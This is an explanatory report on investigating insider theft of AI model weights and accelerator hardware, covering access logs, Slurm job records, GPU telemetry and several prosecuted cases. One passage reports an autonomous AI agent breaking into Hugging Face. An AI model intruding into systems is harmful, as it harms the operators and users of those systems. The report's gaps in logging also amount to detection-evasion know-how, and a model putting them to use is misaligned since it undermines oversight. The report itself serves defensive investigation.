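# Insider theft of AI models and hardware: how investigators link a loss to a member of staff, and when the evidence is enough to accuse

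## What can be stolen, who counts as an insider, and what records exist

Insider theft of AI models and hardware occurs when someone the owner has given access steals a trained model or the machines that train and run models. The thief uses a valid badge or account, and so sets off no alarm and breaks no lock. Dozens of colleagues may have the same access, and often nobody sees the theft. Investigators therefore try to link the loss to one person using records the site already keeps, such as equipment lists, door and camera records, and computer logs.

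### Weights, accelerators and drives

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, often over weeks and on thousands of chips, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and can remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Nobody can recall the copies once they have spread.

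The files are not very large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each (a common format), takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Copying it would take about four and a half hours over a network connection of one gigabit per second, and less than half an hour over one ten times faster. A transfer of that size ought to stand out in the network records of most offices, but it may not in those of a data centre, where machines move terabytes all day.

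Someone who steals a model by copying it leaves the original file in place, with the same name and size, and the model goes on answering its users, so a stocktake will not reveal the theft. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes weight theft as making and distributing an unauthorised copy, which puts the model beyond its developer's control. At most, logs on the site will show which account opened the file, or a burst of outgoing data. If nobody logged these events, or the system has since deleted the logs, the owner may learn of the theft only when the model turns up somewhere else.

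Hardware is different because a stolen item is physically missing. An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), that does the heavy computation of AI, and each one has its own serial number. If a server held eight on Friday and holds seven on Monday, investigators know roughly when the chip went missing, and its serial number can identify it if it reappears on the second-hand market. The trade is apparently active. *Highway Robbery Goes High-Tech as Thieves Target America’s AI Boom* (Eastman, 2026) relays reports that crews have stolen more than $100 million of data-centre equipment since June. That total includes copper wire and cooling systems as well as chips, so it is only a rough guide to accelerator losses, and even less reliable as a measure of theft by staff.

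A stolen storage drive leaves an empty slot, as a stolen chip does, but the more serious loss may be the files on it. An inventory will show only that a cheap part is missing.

### Insiders and their motives

In this report, an insider is anyone with authorised access to a site or system, including contractors, interns, technicians from a server's manufacturer, and recent leavers whose access still works. This is slightly wider than the definition used by Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which covers employees and contractors with privileged access. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US intelligence community's research agency, that outsiders must first get past a company's defences, whereas insiders begin with legitimate credentials and know their way around.

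An insider's authorisation is usually partial. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, over a recording device found behind a television in an executive conference room. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he had no authority to enter that room. On the prosecutors' account, he was therefore an intruder there despite being an employee. OpenAI says it lost no model weights, source code or customer data. No plea had been reported as of 14 October, and he is presumed innocent.

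An outsider can also look like an insider, which matters more for anyone reading a log. Early in October 2026, an unauthorised party used internal credentials of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms, to get into customers' accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). Investigators attributed the breach to a well-known criminal group with a financial motive, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A log that recorded only which credentials someone used would have shown Fireworks' own credentials, with no sign that an outsider was using them.

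Insiders steal for several reasons, and each tends to leave different traces. Some sell chips or a copy of a file for money, so investigators look for payments and buyers. Others take material to a new employer or a company of their own. Reese and colleagues cite former Tesla engineers whom the company accused in 2019 of taking its driver-assistance code to a job with a Chinese firm. In such cases, investigators often check the resignation date first. An insider may also work for a state, which can supply money, training and patience. Still others publish the material or give it to the press, out of grievance or because they believe the public should have it. They may make no profit, so a search of their bank accounts would find nothing.

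These motives can overlap, as career ambition and a state's interest did in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in California convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026), prosecutors said that he had founded a start-up in China while still at Google and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology. He had also applied to a Chinese talent programme that prosecutors described as government-sponsored, writing that he wanted to help the country reach an international level of computing power. By contrast, prosecutors in the OpenAI case alleged no motive and no direction by a foreign government in the material they had released by mid-October.

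### The records a secured site keeps

No single department holds everything an investigator needs. The division of labour below is typical, though it varies from site to site.

| Record | Usual keeper | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Hardware or asset team | Which serial number belongs in which slot, and when someone last checked | When the item left, between two checks |
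| Door record | Building security, sometimes a landlord or contractor | Which badge opened which door, and when | Who carried the badge, and who followed through the open door |
| Camera footage | Building security | Who was there, by what route, carrying what | Blind spots, and the contents of a closed bag |
| File access record | IT or security team, or an outside cloud provider | Which account opened or copied a file, and when | Who was at the keyboard |
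| Job log | The team that runs the computing cluster | Who ran which task on which machines, from when to when, and how it ended | Why a task stopped |
| Machine performance record | Data-centre engineers | Speed, load, temperature, errors and installed parts | Whether a part failed, came loose or left the building |

Door records and file access records are both access logs. They show which badge opened a door or which account accessed a file, and when. The machine performance record consists of readings that a computer automatically takes of itself many times an hour so that engineers can spot faults.

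Reese and colleagues describe a very small system with a job log and machine readings. The US standards institute NIST ran a server to test software from outside research teams. For each submission, the server's scheduler opened a job, reserved a virtual machine with one GPU and released the machine at the end. A web page listed each machine as idle, running or down. Large AI clusters schedule jobs and track machines in the same way, but with thousands of chips.

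Logs can support detailed reconstructions. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, the company reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. An AI model had first distinguished signs of the break-in from routine entries in the server logs. But that intruder was software acting through systems that keep logs. A person who unscrews a chip and puts it in a rucksack may generate only three or four entries, in records that belong to different departments and have clocks that differ by several minutes.

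Investigators also need to know who can alter a record. A file server's administrator may be able to delete log entries that would implicate them. A tamper-evident log makes later changes or deletions detectable, but it cannot restore what someone has removed.

Investigators use the access logs and permission lists to draw up the access pool, meaning everyone who could have taken the item in the period when it disappeared. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers count the employees and contractors who can use, retrain or copy their most advanced internal models, and report whether they log every interaction. They want this information to go to regulators in a confidential annex, since a description of the defences would also help a thief. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to learn the size of any given company's pool.

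### Circumstantial evidence

Nearly everything in the table is circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which someone must infer guilt, unlike a witness's account or a recording of the act itself. Suppose a server is in its rack on Saturday evening and gone on Monday morning. The door record shows that one technician's badge opened the room at 2:10 on Sunday morning, but nobody saw her take anything. She may have stolen the server, she may have come in to replace a fan, or a colleague may have borrowed her badge. Footage of her leaving with a large box would strengthen the case, but it would still be circumstantial because it would not show what was in the box.

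The strength of such a fact as evidence depends on how often it would turn up anyway. If the technician took the server that night, her badge record would almost certainly exist. If she did not, and her duties bring her into the room on one night in ten, the chance of a record is about one in ten. The record is therefore about ten times more probable if she took the server than if she did not, and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. It does not make her guilt ten times more probable than her innocence, because that also depends on how strong the suspicion was beforehand and how many others were in the pool. If she works in the room every night, the ratio falls to about one and the record is almost no evidence against her.

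The evidence needed depends on the action. A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before acting, and questioning the technician requires far less certainty than sending her to prison.

### Known thefts of weights, and the cases that stand in for them

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The main change since then is a breach at Fireworks in early October. The company at first said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). On 9 November it revised this, saying its investigation had found that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal reports. It took about a month to establish that models were involved,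 as one would expect of a theft that leaves every original in place.

Fireworks disclosed a second breach the same day. On 24 October, intruders had entered through an outside cloud provider, reached its development machines and run an unauthorised task there. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data the company said were compromised, and *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also names weights. Both accounts are second-hand, and Greig, writing a day after the notice, mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data".

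The December 2025 statement now needs a narrow qualification, because a company has publicly acknowledged a breach that reached models. Fireworks mainly serves openly available models, so the affected files were probably customers' adapted versions rather than a leading developer's flagship model. The word "incomplete" suggests that at least some of them would not have run. The early-October intruders were also outside criminals. No court appears to have tried an insider for stealing the weights of a frontier model.

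Evidence on how to identify an insider therefore has to come from related cases. Hardware thefts leave the most physical evidence, because a missing chip gives investigators a date and lets them check door records, camera footage and inventories. These cases are a good guide to investigating the theft of a server or drive, but they are less useful when someone sends a copy over a network, since investigators may not even know when it was sent.

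Trade-secret cases are closer to the theft of model weights. Over about a year, Ding used the access he had for his job to copy more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account. The documents covered Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, its network cards and the software that ties them together, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*. Like a weight thief, he left the originals in place. But a weight thief has to hide a far larger transfer. Even at a megabyte a page, a high estimate, Ding's documents come to about 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the trillion-parameter model above. Stolen weights can also be run as they are, whereas a rival needs engineers, factories and years to turn chip designs into a computer. Finally, Ding's copies were linked to him because they were in his own account, a link that someone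 who carries weights out on an unmarked drive doesn't leave.

Cases about classified information resemble weight theft in other ways. A person can copy the secret, a limited group has access to it, and the usual motives are to serve a state or to disclose the information. But government agencies vet their staff more thoroughly than most companies can, and they have wider powers to watch and search them.

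People who deal with such losses disagree about what the records justify. Some think the owner has enough to act on when separate records match, such as when a badge entry, a stopped job and a missing part all fit the same person at the same hour. Others hold that access alone shows only who could have taken the item, not who did. A third group focuses on prevention and argues that no single insider should be able to steal a model. This calls for measures such as a two-person rule, under which two authorised people must approve or perform a sensitive action together.

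## From a missing machine to a list of names

When hardware disappears, investigators start with the item and work towards people. They usually confirm that it arrived, establish when it vanished, list everyone who could have reached it, and compare door records, rotas and camera footage. They then look for the item on the second-hand market, watch for another theft, and interview the people still on the list. Few real inquiries follow this order, and sometimes investigators have a suspect before anyone notices a loss. But it makes sense to check the records first, because this takes little effort and investigators can do it without accusing anyone, whereas a hidden camera or a hostile interview can harm an innocent employee.

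### Confirming that the item arrived

Hauliers, loading-dock crews and often warehouse staff handle a server on its way to a data centre. If it disappears in transit, the data centre's door records won't show who took it, and the possible thieves include people nobody at the site has heard of.

Thefts in transit are now too large for an investigator to skip this question. *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, a Tom's Hardware article based on an NBC investigation, reports that thieves have taken $100 million or more of equipment on the road since June. *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment* (Lilly, 2026) describes a theft in late August. A truck disguised as a food-transport vehicle arrived in Oakland, California, on the scheduled day and collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware bound for Fort Worth, Texas. Investigators later traced the shipment to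 San Bernardino County, in southern California, where they lost it.

| Date | Place | Reported value | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Reno, Nevada | $15 million | Semiconductors and Apple products |
| 2026 | Reno, Nevada | $38 million | Data-centre equipment |
| June 2026 | Mojave Desert area | $13 million | Data-centre equipment |
| June 2026 | On the way to Texas | $10 million | Server-rack components |
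| August 2026 | Between Oakland and Fort Worth | $11.4 million | Six pallets of Nvidia hardware |

The NBC investigation did not mention GPUs by name, and police have not disclosed which Nvidia products were on the Oakland pallets.

The Oakland truck left on 29 August, but police did not receive the theft report until 13 September. Police had announced no arrests by 7 November. When a whole truck fails to appear, the buyer at least knows to start with the delivery. If a large order is spread over many trucks and several months, the receiving team may not notice for weeks that part of it never arrived, and by then the loss can look like a theft from the storeroom.

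To find out whether a missing machine ever arrived, investigators follow its serial number through the paperwork. They compare the manufacturer's packing list with the loading dock's scan of what came out of the box. The best proof of arrival is usually a record of the machine first starting up in its rack and sending its serial number to the site's management software. A signed delivery note is weaker evidence, because dock staff tend to sign for pallets without opening them. Tracking devices can also mislead. In one of the thefts that Tom's Hardware describes, the thieves seem to have broadcast false coordinates so that the trailer appeared to be where it should be.

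If the item never arrived, investigators have little reason to suspect the site's own staff, though an insider elsewhere may still have been involved. David Warrick of Overhaul, a supply-chain management firm, told NBC that international syndicates have recruited drivers and warehouse operators. FBI special agent Retalic's *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* describes an investigation into a network of conspirators behind a series of cargo thefts across the United States. A thief's knowledge of the delivery date doesn't point to someone at the data centre, since these groups break into the online accounts of brokers and hauliers and read the schedules there.

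### Fixing the window and listing who could enter

Once investigators know that the item arrived, they need to establish the window in which it could have disappeared. This runs from the last time someone reliably saw the item in place to the first time someone reliably found it gone.

Both ends of the window depend on what the observer checked. Suppose staff count the accelerators in a room at five o'clock on a Friday afternoon and find one missing at nine on Monday morning. The window is 64 hours. But if they only counted servers on Friday, without looking inside, and an engineer last read the chips' serial numbers seven weeks earlier, the window is seven weeks, and everyone who entered the room in that time belongs on the list. A thief who replaces the stolen part with a cheaper one stretches the window further, because a simple count of the filled slots still comes out right.

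Investigators can clear people who had no access during the window, such as a technician hired the following week. But if the window is too narrow, they could clear the thief as well. If someone ticked Friday's list from memory, for example, the chip may have left on Thursday, and investigators would be examining only the people who worked that weekend. So they ask whoever made the last sighting how they knew the chip was there, and they keep the earlier date in case the later one is wrong. Inventories are also sometimes wrong, and the chip may be in another rack.

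Investigators next draw up the access pool. They can start with the door system's list of permissions, but it is usually too short. It may leave out escorted cleaners and alarm engineers, landlord's staff with a metal key, and visitors who signed a paper book at reception. The pool should also include whoever runs the door system, since that person may be able to issue a badge and cancel it afterwards. Some people could have taken the item without entering the room. For example, if an engineer removed a faulty accelerator and sent it for repair, the pool includes everyone who handled the parcel.

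This step only rules out people who could not have reached the item. If one person acted alone, a list cut from forty names to four still includes three innocent people.

### Comparing door records, rotas and cameras

Investigators now put the records on a single timeline, correcting for differences between the clocks. A simple test is to have someone badge through a door in front of the camera and compare the two times. If the camera's clock is six minutes fast, a person who badged in at 2:10 appears on film at 2:16. Without the correction, investigators may mistake that person for a colleague who badged in at 2:15. They also need to know whether the clock was wrong by the same amount on the night of the theft.

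The rota shows which visits in the door record were expected, and footage shows whether the person who came in was the badge's owner. A mismatch is often the most useful result. If the footage shows someone other than the badge's owner, somebody borrowed or copied the badge. If it shows someone with no badge entry, that person probably followed someone else through the open door.

Evidence of who left matters more than evidence of who arrived, because the thief has to get the item out. A server with eight accelerators can weigh well over 100 kilograms, so moving it takes a trolley or several people, and investigators will check the lifts and the loading dock. A single accelerator or a storage drive fits in a rucksack, so even clear footage of the exit may show only people going home with bags. Many sites do not ask staff to badge out, so the door record may not give a departure time either.

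A shift rota doesn't reliably show whether someone had an innocent reason to be in the building. An engineer who appears at three in the morning without a scheduled shift may have answered an alarm, or swapped shifts with a colleague without telling the person who keeps the rota. A thief who works nights has a legitimate reason to be there when the building is empty.

Missing footage can also mislead investigators. Many camera systems record over their own files after a few weeks, so footage may survive from only the last part of a seven-week window. Someone who visited in that part can become the main suspect just because there is more material about them than about earlier visitors. Investigators need to mark the earlier weeks as unexamined before they compare anyone.

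### Tracing serial numbers and sales

A thief who wants money has to sell the item, so investigators can work backwards from the buyer without checking everyone who had access. The owner can give the serial number to the manufacturer, repair firms and resale sites, and wait for it to appear in a listing or warranty claim.

*Former CBP IT employee pleads guilty to stealing and attempting to sell* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, 2024) describes a case in which sales led to an arrest. Xavier Mittakarin worked for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) at a building in Lorton, Virginia. On 13 December 2023 he removed all 27 government laptops held there, worth over $67,000 in total. On 22 March he sold one on eBay for about $2,800, and in May he sold eight more for about $16,700. On 1 August he took the other 18 to a meeting with a buyer who was an undercover officer. Officers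 arrested him and recovered the laptops from his vehicle. He pleaded guilty to theft of government property in October 2024.

The nine sales and the 18 laptops in the vehicle account for every missing machine. They also show that one man had the laptops, which his access to the storeroom could not show. But the first sale came a hundred days after the theft, so anyone who had searched eBay for the first month and found nothing would have been wrong to rule out a resale.

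A serial number identifies the object, but the person selling it may have bought it in good faith. Investigators have to follow the chain of sales back until it reaches a person in the access pool. A match on the model alone is much weaker evidence, since thousands of people may own the same model. The trace may also stop at a border. Scott Cornell of TAPA Americas, a cargo security group, estimates that six or seven in ten stolen shipments of all kinds end up overseas, according to Tom's Hardware, which also reports that thieves line up foreign buyers before they steal data-centre equipment. A technician who steals one chip is less likely to have a buyer waiting abroad, and so more likely to use an ordinary resale site.

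### Watching for a repeat, and the interview

If equipment keeps going missing, investigators can record the next loss instead of reconstructing past ones. They may hide a camera, put a numbered seal on each case, or check serial numbers every morning, which narrows the period in which a machine could have disappeared from weeks to a day.

A postal case from Portland, Maine, shows how persuasive the result can be, although the stolen goods were gift cards, scratch tickets and cash. Andrew Fossett, a postal employee, stole from the mail between February and May 2022. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maine's *USPS Employee Pleads Guilty to Theft of Mail*, video showed him opening 128 envelopes, taking the contents from 12 of them, and tearing up and throwing envelopes out of his vehicle 27 times. He admitted the conduct in an interview and pleaded guilty. He could have argued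 that a single torn envelope was an accident, but dozens of filmed incidents left no room for that argument.

A recording of this kind shows the act, so it rules out a borrowed badge or an innocent visit. It proves only the filmed theft, and investigators still have to connect earlier thefts to it through the method or the type of part. The camera can record anyone if it covers a storeroom, but can implicate only the suspect if it covers the suspect's desk. The law on covert filming at work varies from place to place, and waiting to film a theft risks another loss. Covert filming also will not catch someone who steals once and stops, as a person who wants a single drive full of model weights might well do.

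Investigators tend to interview suspects late, because the questions reveal what the investigators know and give a guilty person time to get rid of evidence. They ask for an account of the evening the machine went missing before they show the door record, so that the suspect cannot fit the account to the record. An innocent explanation can clear someone in minutes, for example if a manager confirms having asked them to move the server.

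Confessions need checking too. People under pressure sometimes admit to things they did not do, and "I took it" may mean only that the person took a machine to the workshop. An admission is most valuable when it leads investigators to something new that they can verify, such as the account the person used to sell the parts.

### The Calais border-post case

On 11 September 2026, Weidmayer (*US border agent charged with stealing computer parts at Maine office*, 2026) reported federal charges against a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) supervisor in Calais, Maine, on the Canadian border. The supervisor, Terry "Jiajia" Liu, faces one charge of stealing government property and one of damaging it. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal (*緬因海關中國籍主管 被控竊CBP電腦昂貴零件販售牟利*). The details below are allegations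 that have not been tested at trial, and they come from press accounts of a sworn statement by FBI agent Christopher J. White.

The affidavit concerns 46 Department of Homeland Security computers at three border facilities. Tom's Hardware, citing the local news site The Maine Wire, reports that investigators found replaced processors in 39 machines, swapped memory in six and changed hard drives in eight. These add up to 53 changes, so some computers had more than one. Older chips, some from Intel's low-end Pentium line, had replaced recent Intel processors, and some computers had less memory or storage than before.

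Every computer was still on its desk and presumably still started, so a stocktake by asset number would have shown nothing wrong. The discrepancy appeared only when someone compared the parts inside with the original specification. That comparison alone could not establish a theft, because a supplier who delivered the wrong processors would have caused the same mismatch.

Neither Tom's Hardware nor World Journal reports what first made anyone suspicious. The earliest warning sign they describe is a written order from the port director, Theodore Cummings, to Liu: "Please do not move any computers or computer parts." World Journal's *中國男奮鬥成美國CBP高管 卻因圖小利被捕* places this order before the cameras were installed, so managers apparently had some concern about Liu and the computers before they had any footage. This is a guess, but a slow machine or a colleague's complaint may have prompted that concern.

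Liu's job included limited IT support, without authority to modify computers. He therefore had an ordinary reason to be near them and, on a night shift, to be in the building. Door records and rotas could have shown that he was among those able to reach the machines, but they could hardly have distinguished him from other staff on the same shifts. The order makes it difficult for him to argue that he thought he had permission, but it does not show that he took anything.

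The hidden cameras linked Liu directly to the missing parts. According to the affidavit, they recorded him during the midnight shift taking government computers to a training room and opening them. In one recording he scraped the thermal paste (a heat-conducting compound) off a processor with a screwdriver and fitted a replacement chip. In another he removed a memory module and put it in his desk drawer. If the description is accurate, the footage identifies him and rules out a supplier's mistake, at least for the machines filmed. Press accounts do not give the number of those machines, which may be far below 46.

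Sales records extend the case to the earlier months. Investigators found 13 emails containing shipping labels and receipts, sent between a personal account and Liu's official address. The labels and receipts came from a trade-in programme run by Newegg, an online electronics retailer, and the receipts were for the same models as the missing processors. Newegg's records showed that he had traded in Core i7 chips of that generation 16 times between May 2025 and July 2026, at offers of $200 to $210 each. His American Express records contained three $200 credits from Newegg.

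These records tie Liu to the sale of chips like the missing ones and suggest when the thefts took place, which the inventory could not do. However, the reports describe chips of the same model and do not mention matching serial numbers, so without other evidence he could say that he had traded in his own chips. If each trade-in covered one chip, the records also account for only 16 of the 39 processors, and a little over $3,200 in credit.

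The affidavit fills much of that gap with an admission. Liu reportedly told investigators that he had replaced parts in government computers with weaker ones from Amazon and Newegg and had sent the originals to the trade-in programme. He first said he wanted to improve the computers' performance and was frustrated by slow repairs, but later acknowledged that the changes had made the machines worse. This is the FBI's summary of the conversation, and his lawyers may dispute its wording or how the agents obtained the admission. But investigators can check much of it against purchase orders and Newegg's files, which makes it stronger evidence than an admission alone.

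Because someone had put unfamiliar parts into border-security computers, investigators also had to consider spying. World Journal reports that the affidavit does not suggest the replacement parts were meant for spying. The government estimates that restoring the missing parts would cost $20,460, and that replacing all 46 computers would cost $105,800 before labour.

Liu appeared before a federal magistrate judge in Bangor on 10 September. He gave up his right to a preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors would have had to show probable cause, but asked for a hearing on the government's request to keep him in custody. The judge held him until that hearing. Prosecutors cited his foreign travel and contacts and his home near the Canadian border, which are relevant to whether he would return to court but not to who took the processors. He is presumed innocent, and the September reports mention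 no plea and no statement from a defence lawyer. The closest available account of his side is the reasons he reportedly gave the agents.

### The Apple engineer and the missing server

Investigators relied more on badge records and cameras in the case of Xiaolang Zhang, a hardware engineer on Apple's self-driving car project. The FBI set out the evidence in a criminal complaint in July 2018. Zhang took paternity leave in April that year and travelled to China. On 30 April he told his supervisor that he was resigning to move back there and would work for XMotors, a Chinese car start-up. The supervisor thought he was being evasive and called Apple's security staff.

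They found that his activity on the company network had risen sharply in the days before the meeting. Door records and camera footage showed that he was on Apple's campus on the evening of Saturday 28 April. He had gone into the project's laboratories and left carrying a large box. He admitted to Apple's investigators that he had taken a Linux server and circuit boards from the hardware laboratory and transferred company files to his wife's laptop. The FBI arrested him in July at San Jose airport, when he was about to fly to China. He pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets in August 2022.

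The door record was stronger evidence here than it could have been in Calais, because Zhang was on leave and had no shift to explain a visit to the laboratory on a Saturday evening, two days before he resigned. The footage dealt with the possibility that somebody else had used his badge. It could not show what was in the box, so Apple relied on Zhang's admission for that.

Apple also started with a departing employee and looked for what he might have taken, rather than starting with a missing server and a building full of engineers. This saved time, and his admission showed that the approach had worked. If he had denied everything, Apple would have needed to establish when someone last saw the server and who else had entered the laboratory since then. No court had to consider those questions, because the charge concerned a 25-page file of circuit-board schematics, not the server.

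## What job logs and machine performance records can show

When a part goes missing from an AI cluster, the job log and the machine performance record can narrow the time of the loss from a window of several days to ten minutes. Investigators therefore rarely have to rely on anyone's memory of when the part was last in place, as Apple might have had to with its server. But a broken chip can leave almost the same entries in these records as a stolen one.

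### What the scheduler records

Researchers on a large cluster usually submit a job, which is a program plus a request such as 64 accelerators for two days, and a scheduler assigns the machines. Slurm, which ran the jobs on the NIST test server, is one of the most widely used schedulers.

Slurm's accounting command, sacct, retrieves the job log for a single job or for everything one user has run, according to *sacct*, the University of Sheffield's guide for its researchers. The manual that comes with Debian Linux lists the available fields, including the user, machines, times, final state, exit code, data read from disk and energy consumed, though a site may not collect the last two.

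The final state shows how a job ended, such as by finishing, failing, running out of time or losing a machine. If someone cancels a job with Slurm's own command, the log also records that person's user number. But if someone logs in to the machine and kills the program directly, the log usually shows only a failure and the number of the signal that stopped it. Investigators then need the machine's login record to find out who sent the signal.

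Sites also choose how much job data to keep. According to the manual from SchedMD, which maintains Slurm, users can retrieve an old job's script only if the site has turned on a setting that stores scripts. Without the script, investigators may know that a job called "test" ran for three hours on four machines, but not what it did.

Before repairing a machine, an administrator takes it out of service, and Slurm then starts no new jobs on it. The administrator has to type a reason, which Slurm stores with the time and the account. The reason is free text, so an entry such as "bad GPU" doesn't prove that the GPU was faulty. Automatic health checks also take machines out of service, often under the "root" account, which has full control of the system and which several administrators may also be able to use. Investigators can compare the stated reason with the machine's own readings. If the entry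 blames memory errors but the accelerator logged none in the preceding week, they have reason to question whoever made the entry.

### What the machine performance record contains

Nvidia's standard tool, nvidia-smi, lists every Nvidia accelerator that a server can detect, and can report each one's model, serial number, temperature, power draw, speed, load and memory error count. A second Nvidia tool, DCGM, collects these readings across a whole cluster. On data-centre models the electronic serial number matches the one printed on the board, so staff can check the inventory without opening a case. A daily parts list like this from the Calais computers would have shown the day each processor changed.

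The software that controls the accelerators also writes numbered error codes to the server's log. Error 79 means the software has lost contact with a card. The cause may be heat, a power problem, a loose connection or a failing chip. The card then disappears from the list, so the list alone cannot show whether a missing card has failed in its slot or been stolen.

Load readings can mislead too. In a large training job, accelerators constantly wait for one another to exchange results. If one stalls, the others may still show 100 per cent load when they are only waiting, and only a drop in their power draw shows that they are doing no useful work.

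Many servers contain a small management controller that keeps running when the main computer is off. It logs shutdowns and restarts and, on some models, the opening of the case. This may be the most useful log for investigating a suspected theft, because the server's other logs stop while somebody is working inside it.

### An invented timeline

The following example is invented. A server holds eight accelerators, and three systems produce these entries on one night.

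| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 01:58 | Door record | A technician's badge opens the machine room |
| 02:05 | Scheduler | An account puts the server into maintenance |
| 02:10 | Machine performance record | Eight serial numbers |
| 02:20 | Machine performance record | Seven serial numbers |
| 02:31 | Door record | The same badge opens the door from the inside |

The server detected the eighth card at 02:10 but not at 02:20, and comparing the lists from those two times shows which serial number disappeared. The badge was in the room throughout those ten minutes. That holds even if the clocks disagree by ten minutes, because the badge arrived 12 minutes before the first list and left 11 minutes after the second.

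These records do not show that the card left the server, let alone the room. They also do not show who carried the badge or whether anyone else was there. Somebody could have entered the maintenance command from another building.

Engineers normally shut a server down before they remove an accelerator card, since few servers allow removal while they are running. If the management controller's log shows no shutdown between 02:10 and 02:20, the card probably lost contact while still in its slot. If the log shows one, somebody had ten minutes to switch the server off, open it, remove the card and start it again. Large servers can take several minutes just to restart, so investigators should time the work on an identical machine before they accuse anyone.

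Investigators should also test innocent explanations against the records. A misprinted serial number can explain why the inventory and the server disagree for months, but not why the number of cards in the server fell from eight to seven within ten minutes. A wrong label on the server is more dangerous, because if the server is actually in the room next door, investigators have the badge record for the wrong room.

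When a technician replaces a faulty card in an eight-card machine, the machine's records should still show eight serial numbers, one of them new. If they show only seven, the technician may have removed the faulty card without replacing it, perhaps because there was no spare. In that case there should be a repair ticket, and the old card should be on a shelf or on its way back to the manufacturer.

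The most likely innocent explanation is that the card failed. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. It attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs, or about 2.7 a day. At that rate, a given server with eight GPUs has such a fault about once every two years, and the chance of one starting in any particular ten minutes is about one in 100,000.

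The fault may have caused the technician's visit, in which case their timing is not a coincidence. If the card began to produce errors at 01:40, that would explain why the technician came, why the server went into maintenance and why the card then vanished from the list. The entries in the table are about as probable if the card was faulty as if it was stolen, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Readings from before 01:58 are more informative. A run of errors that evening points to a repair, but a healthy card, no ticket and no call to the technician would be hard to explain if the visit was for a repair.

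Failure rates also matter if investigators search the whole site for suspicious timelines instead of starting from one server. A cluster like Meta's would have about seven GPU faults in a 64-hour weekend, and a technician may well have been beside some of those machines. Meta's figures cover only faults that interrupted one training run on 2024 hardware, and many of them would not have removed a card from the list, so a site's own repair history is a better guide to what is normal there.

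### Matching reads of a model file to jobs

Copying a model leaves nothing missing from an inventory, so investigators look for a read of the model file that nobody's work explains. They compare the job log with the storage system's log of file reads. The storage log should record the account, the machine and the amount read. A read matches a job if the same account was running that job on the same machine at the time and the job needed that model.

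In another invented example, a storage log shows 400 complete reads of a 2-terabyte model in a month. Of these, 380 fall within training or testing jobs, four are weekly backups, 12 come from an engineer trying out the model by hand, and three come from a machine with a slow clock. The remaining read took place at three in the morning, from a machine that normally prepares data. Investigators could not practically check all 400 reads, but they can ask one person about this one. It is only a lead, since the account's owner may have an ordinary explanation.

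When matching records, investigators also have to allow for how clusters load models. Developers often split the weights across many files, and each machine in a job may read only its own share. Investigators therefore add up each account's reads over several weeks as well as looking for single large ones. Slurm's disk figures offer a rough check, because a job that needed to read the model once but read twice its size is worth looking into. However, these figures are totals and do not show which files were read.

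A read that matches a logged job may still be part of a theft. An employee can load the weights for a genuine job and copy them in the same session. The storage log shows only that the data reached a machine inside the site, so investigators need records of outgoing traffic or attached drives to learn whether it went further.

The method works better when staff rarely read the weights file directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that fewer people should be able to reach model weights on their own, and that staff should do their usual machine-learning work through interfaces the company can secure. In a laboratory run that way, a direct read by a person's account would be unusual enough to investigate every time. If 200 researchers instead load weights straight from shared storage, most unmatched reads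 will come from untidy but honest work.

### Accounts that do not identify a person

Automated accounts often do much of the reading of model files. Laboratories create them to run backups, test new versions of a model or copy it to the servers that customers use. Anyone who can read the file containing an account's password or digital key can act as that account. A team may also share one login for convenience. In both cases the log records the credential rather than the person, so the access pool includes everyone who could have used that credential.

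To link the credential to a person, investigators look for what the user did just before using it. Someone may have logged in under their own name and then switched to the shared account, and many systems log that switch. The address of the connecting computer can also help, and so can the door record if the connection came from a desk in the building. If ten people connect through the same gateway with the same key, investigators may not be able to tell them apart from the logs.

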